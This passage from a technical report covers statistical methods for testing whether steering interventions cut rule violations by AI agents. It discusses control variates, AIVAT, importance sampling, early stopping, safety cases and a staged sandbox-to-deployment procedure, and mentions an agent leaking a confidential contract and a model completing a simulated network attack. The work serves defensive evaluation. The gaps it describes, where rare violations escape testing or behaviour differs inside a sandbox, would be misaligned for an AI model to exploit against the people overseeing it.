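The last assumption matters a lot. If the pool has only twice as many tasks as the evaluator runs, the variance falls by 18% and the test needs 480 runs per arm. A predictor with a correlation of 0.6 saves money only when each prediction costs less than a ninth as much as a real run. Liu and colleagues' world model wouldn't meet that limit, since simulating their agents took about as long as running them.

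A correlation of 0.6 is also hard to reach when violations are rare. If every task carries the same 2% risk, even a perfect estimate of that risk has no correlation with which runs go wrong. To reach 0.6 with the same average risk, about 5% of the tasks would have to carry all the risk, with violations in 37% of their runs, and the predictor would have to identify these tasks perfectly.

Control variates work best for averages and can't replace the zero-violation test. If the intervention creates a new kind of violation that the predictor misses, only real runs will reveal it.

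*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) compares correcting predictions with using them directly, though on ordinary machine-learning test sets instead of agents. Random sampling with this kind of correction beat random sampling alone on every dataset. Using the predictions directly gave biased results, and it worked better with a predictor that had learned from examples of the task than with one that hadn't.

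### Removing luck from each run

Poker researchers use a more detailed control variate called AIVAT, which corrects a result for luck at every step. The same method could work for a steered agent, because the evaluator knows the probabilities of its actions. If v(h, a) is a model's prediction of the outcome after action a at history h, the corrected outcome of a run is

Y + Σₜ [Σₐ π′(a | hₜ) v(hₜ, a) − v(hₜ, aₜ)]

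Each bracket is the prediction averaged over all the actions the agent might have taken, minus the prediction for the action it took. These corrections average to zero no matter how poor the predictions are.

In the invoice example, take a run in which the intervened agent opens the folder and leaks the contract. With perfect predictions, the corrected outcome is

1 + (0.06 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 1) = 0.06

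If the agent opens the folder but leaves the contract out, the corrected outcome is 0 + (0.06 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0), which is also 0.06. It is 0.06 again if the agent opens only the invoice, so a single run would give the true leak rate. Real savings are smaller because the predictions are imperfect and the environment adds randomness.

AIVAT greatly reduces the number of hands needed to evaluate language models at poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that 5,000 hands with AIVAT are as informative as about 150,000 without it, which would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 configurations of language-model agents. But evaluators know the probability of every card in poker, and they don't know how likely a website is to return an error. Neither study tested steering the models' activations.

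The benefit of lower variance also depends on how strict a guarantee the evaluator wants. Li and colleagues compared two methods that let an evaluator check the results after every hand and stop once they are precise enough. AIVAT reduced the number of hands by a factor of 74 with a method whose guarantee holds only approximately, but by a factor of 1.37 with one designed for an exact guarantee.

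The exact method has to allow for the largest possible outcome, even if no run comes close to it. If corrected outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the method's margin after t runs is at least 14.8/t. A margin of one percentage point therefore takes at least 1,476 runs, even if every run gives the same result.

### Choosing which situations to test

If violations are concentrated in certain tasks, the evaluator can run those tasks more often and reweight the results. Suppose 10% of tasks involve confidential files and have a violation rate of 20%, while the others have a rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is 2.09%. If half the runs go to each group, the evaluator computes

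0.1 × (rate with confidential files) + 0.9 × (rate without them)

This stratified sample needs less than a quarter as many runs as a simple random sample to reach the same precision. The apparently safe group still needs many runs, because the evaluator may have chosen the groups from the original agent's log, and the intervention may have made some tasks in that group dangerous.

Adaptive sampling goes further and learns during the test which conditions cause failures. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested this on simulated vehicles and aircraft. A neural network chose disturbances at each step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in an aircraft's sensors, and importance weights corrected for how unusual they were. Each method had 50,000 simulated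 runs per estimate, and ten million ordinary runs provided the reference:

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, ordinary sampling | Average error, older adaptive method | Average error, new adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

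The new method was the most accurate on all four systems. On the last two, the older adaptive method underestimated the failure rate by 91% on average. Another baseline learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, so it sampled only one of the two ways the pendulum could fall and estimated about half the true failure rate.

More samples don't always solve this problem. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested four adaptive methods on an F-16 simulator with a failure rate of 0.43%. Their two new methods underestimated the rate by 61% and 66% after 400,000 and 505,000 samples. The two standard methods gave estimates close to zero after about 900,000 and 1.2 million samples. Ordinary sampling with 400,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 2.4% of the true rate.

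An evaluator could use the same idea to vary an agent's environment, which steering can't change. In the earlier example of a misconfigured server that appears once in 100 runs, the evaluator can put one in half the sandbox runs and give each of those runs a weight of 1/50. But the vehicle and aircraft simulators had only a few numerical disturbances with known probabilities, and it is much harder to define a distribution over everything an agent might read. Failures found by adaptive search can be a good reason to reject an intervention, but finding none is only a weak reason to approve it.

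### Stopping early

An evaluator who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops at the first good result will often get a false positive. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, this happened 61% of the time when there was no real difference between the players. The evaluator should either fix the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool, optstop, that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. These reductions are relative to a plan of 200 tasks with ten runs each, according to *Knowing When to Stop*. A 97% reduction leaves about 60 runs, and if none of them contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would still be about 5%. Stopping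 early is particularly risky for rare events, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

Evaluators can also save compute by ending each run as soon as its outcome seems predictable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, *EarlyEval* (2026) stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. This changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. An error of that size would matter little for a success rate of 60%, but it is more than half of a 2% violation rate. Stopping a run early may also prevent evaluators from seeing a violation that would have happened near its end.

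Some methods skip the agent runs. *PACE* (2026) predicts scores on four agent benchmarks from a small set of simpler test questions. On models left out of the fitting, it ranked about 85% of pairs correctly and cost about a hundredth as much as running enough of the agent tasks to match its accuracy. Its average error was 3.8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a violation rate of 5% from one of 2%. The error may be larger for models unlike the 14 it was fitted to, and an agent with an internal intervention could well be one of these.

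### What safety cases and evaluators accept

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. It has published a template for arguing that a system lacks a dangerous ability and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Its publication list includes no template for internal interventions or for effects estimated from logs, so a developer would have to use its own validation results to justify such an estimate.

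Current practice relies on real runs, often only a few. In an earlier test on a simulated network, AISI ran several leading models about ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could, but ten runs would provide little evidence about a rare violation.

AISI advises evaluators to introduce optstop in stages. They first try it on finished tests, then run it alongside full tests without acting on its results, and let it stop runs only once its record is good enough. An estimator that predicts steering effects from logs could be tested the same way, with its predictions recorded before each real test.

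### A staged procedure

Methods that need little compute can remove most of the poor candidates before the real rollouts begin. The evaluator should write down the largest acceptable violation rate and the stopping rules in advance.

1. Screen the candidates with forward passes on logged histories. Drop an intervention if it has no more effect than random vectors, or if it clearly raises the probability of a dangerous action.
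2. Estimate the closed-loop effect from the log. Drop the intervention if a reliable estimate puts violations above the limit. If the effective sample size is too small or the weights fail their other checks, ignore the estimate and go on to replay.
3. Replay recorded runs from the first action that the intervention changes, with a placebo branch for each one. Drop the intervention if it causes more violations than the placebo by a margin set in advance. Otherwise stop after the planned number of pairs.
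4. Run complete rollouts in an isolated sandbox, with enough different scenarios for the claim. Stop and reject the intervention as soon as the number of violations makes the target impossible to meet. Stop the whole test if the agent reaches anything outside the sandbox.
5. Allow a limited number of real runs, at first only on tasks whose effects can be reversed, with a person approving every irreversible action. Count the attempts that this person blocks as violations. Pause after any serious violation, and expand only when the planned number of runs supports the next bound, for example 299 for 1% and then 2,995 for 0.1%.

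Passing one stage doesn't allow an evaluator to skip the next one unless the claim needs no more evidence. The table gives the minimum for some common decisions:

| Decision | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Dropping a vector that seems to do nothing | Forward passes, with random vectors for comparison |
| Choosing which doses to test | Estimates from logs, or a simulator validated on similar interventions |
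| Ranking doses for use | The same estimates, plus real or sandboxed runs at several doses to catch reversals |
| Rejecting an intervention | Clear damage at logged states, or more violations than the placebo in replay |
| Deciding whether an intervention would have prevented a particular failure | Repeated replays of that run, with a placebo |
| Claiming a fall in violations from 5% to 2% | About 585 runs per arm, or 375 with free predictions that have a correlation of 0.6 |
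| Certifying a violation rate below 1% | 299 independent runs without a violation |
| Certifying a violation rate below 0.1% | 2,995 independent runs without a violation |

Sandboxed runs can support the last three claims only if the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would in real use.
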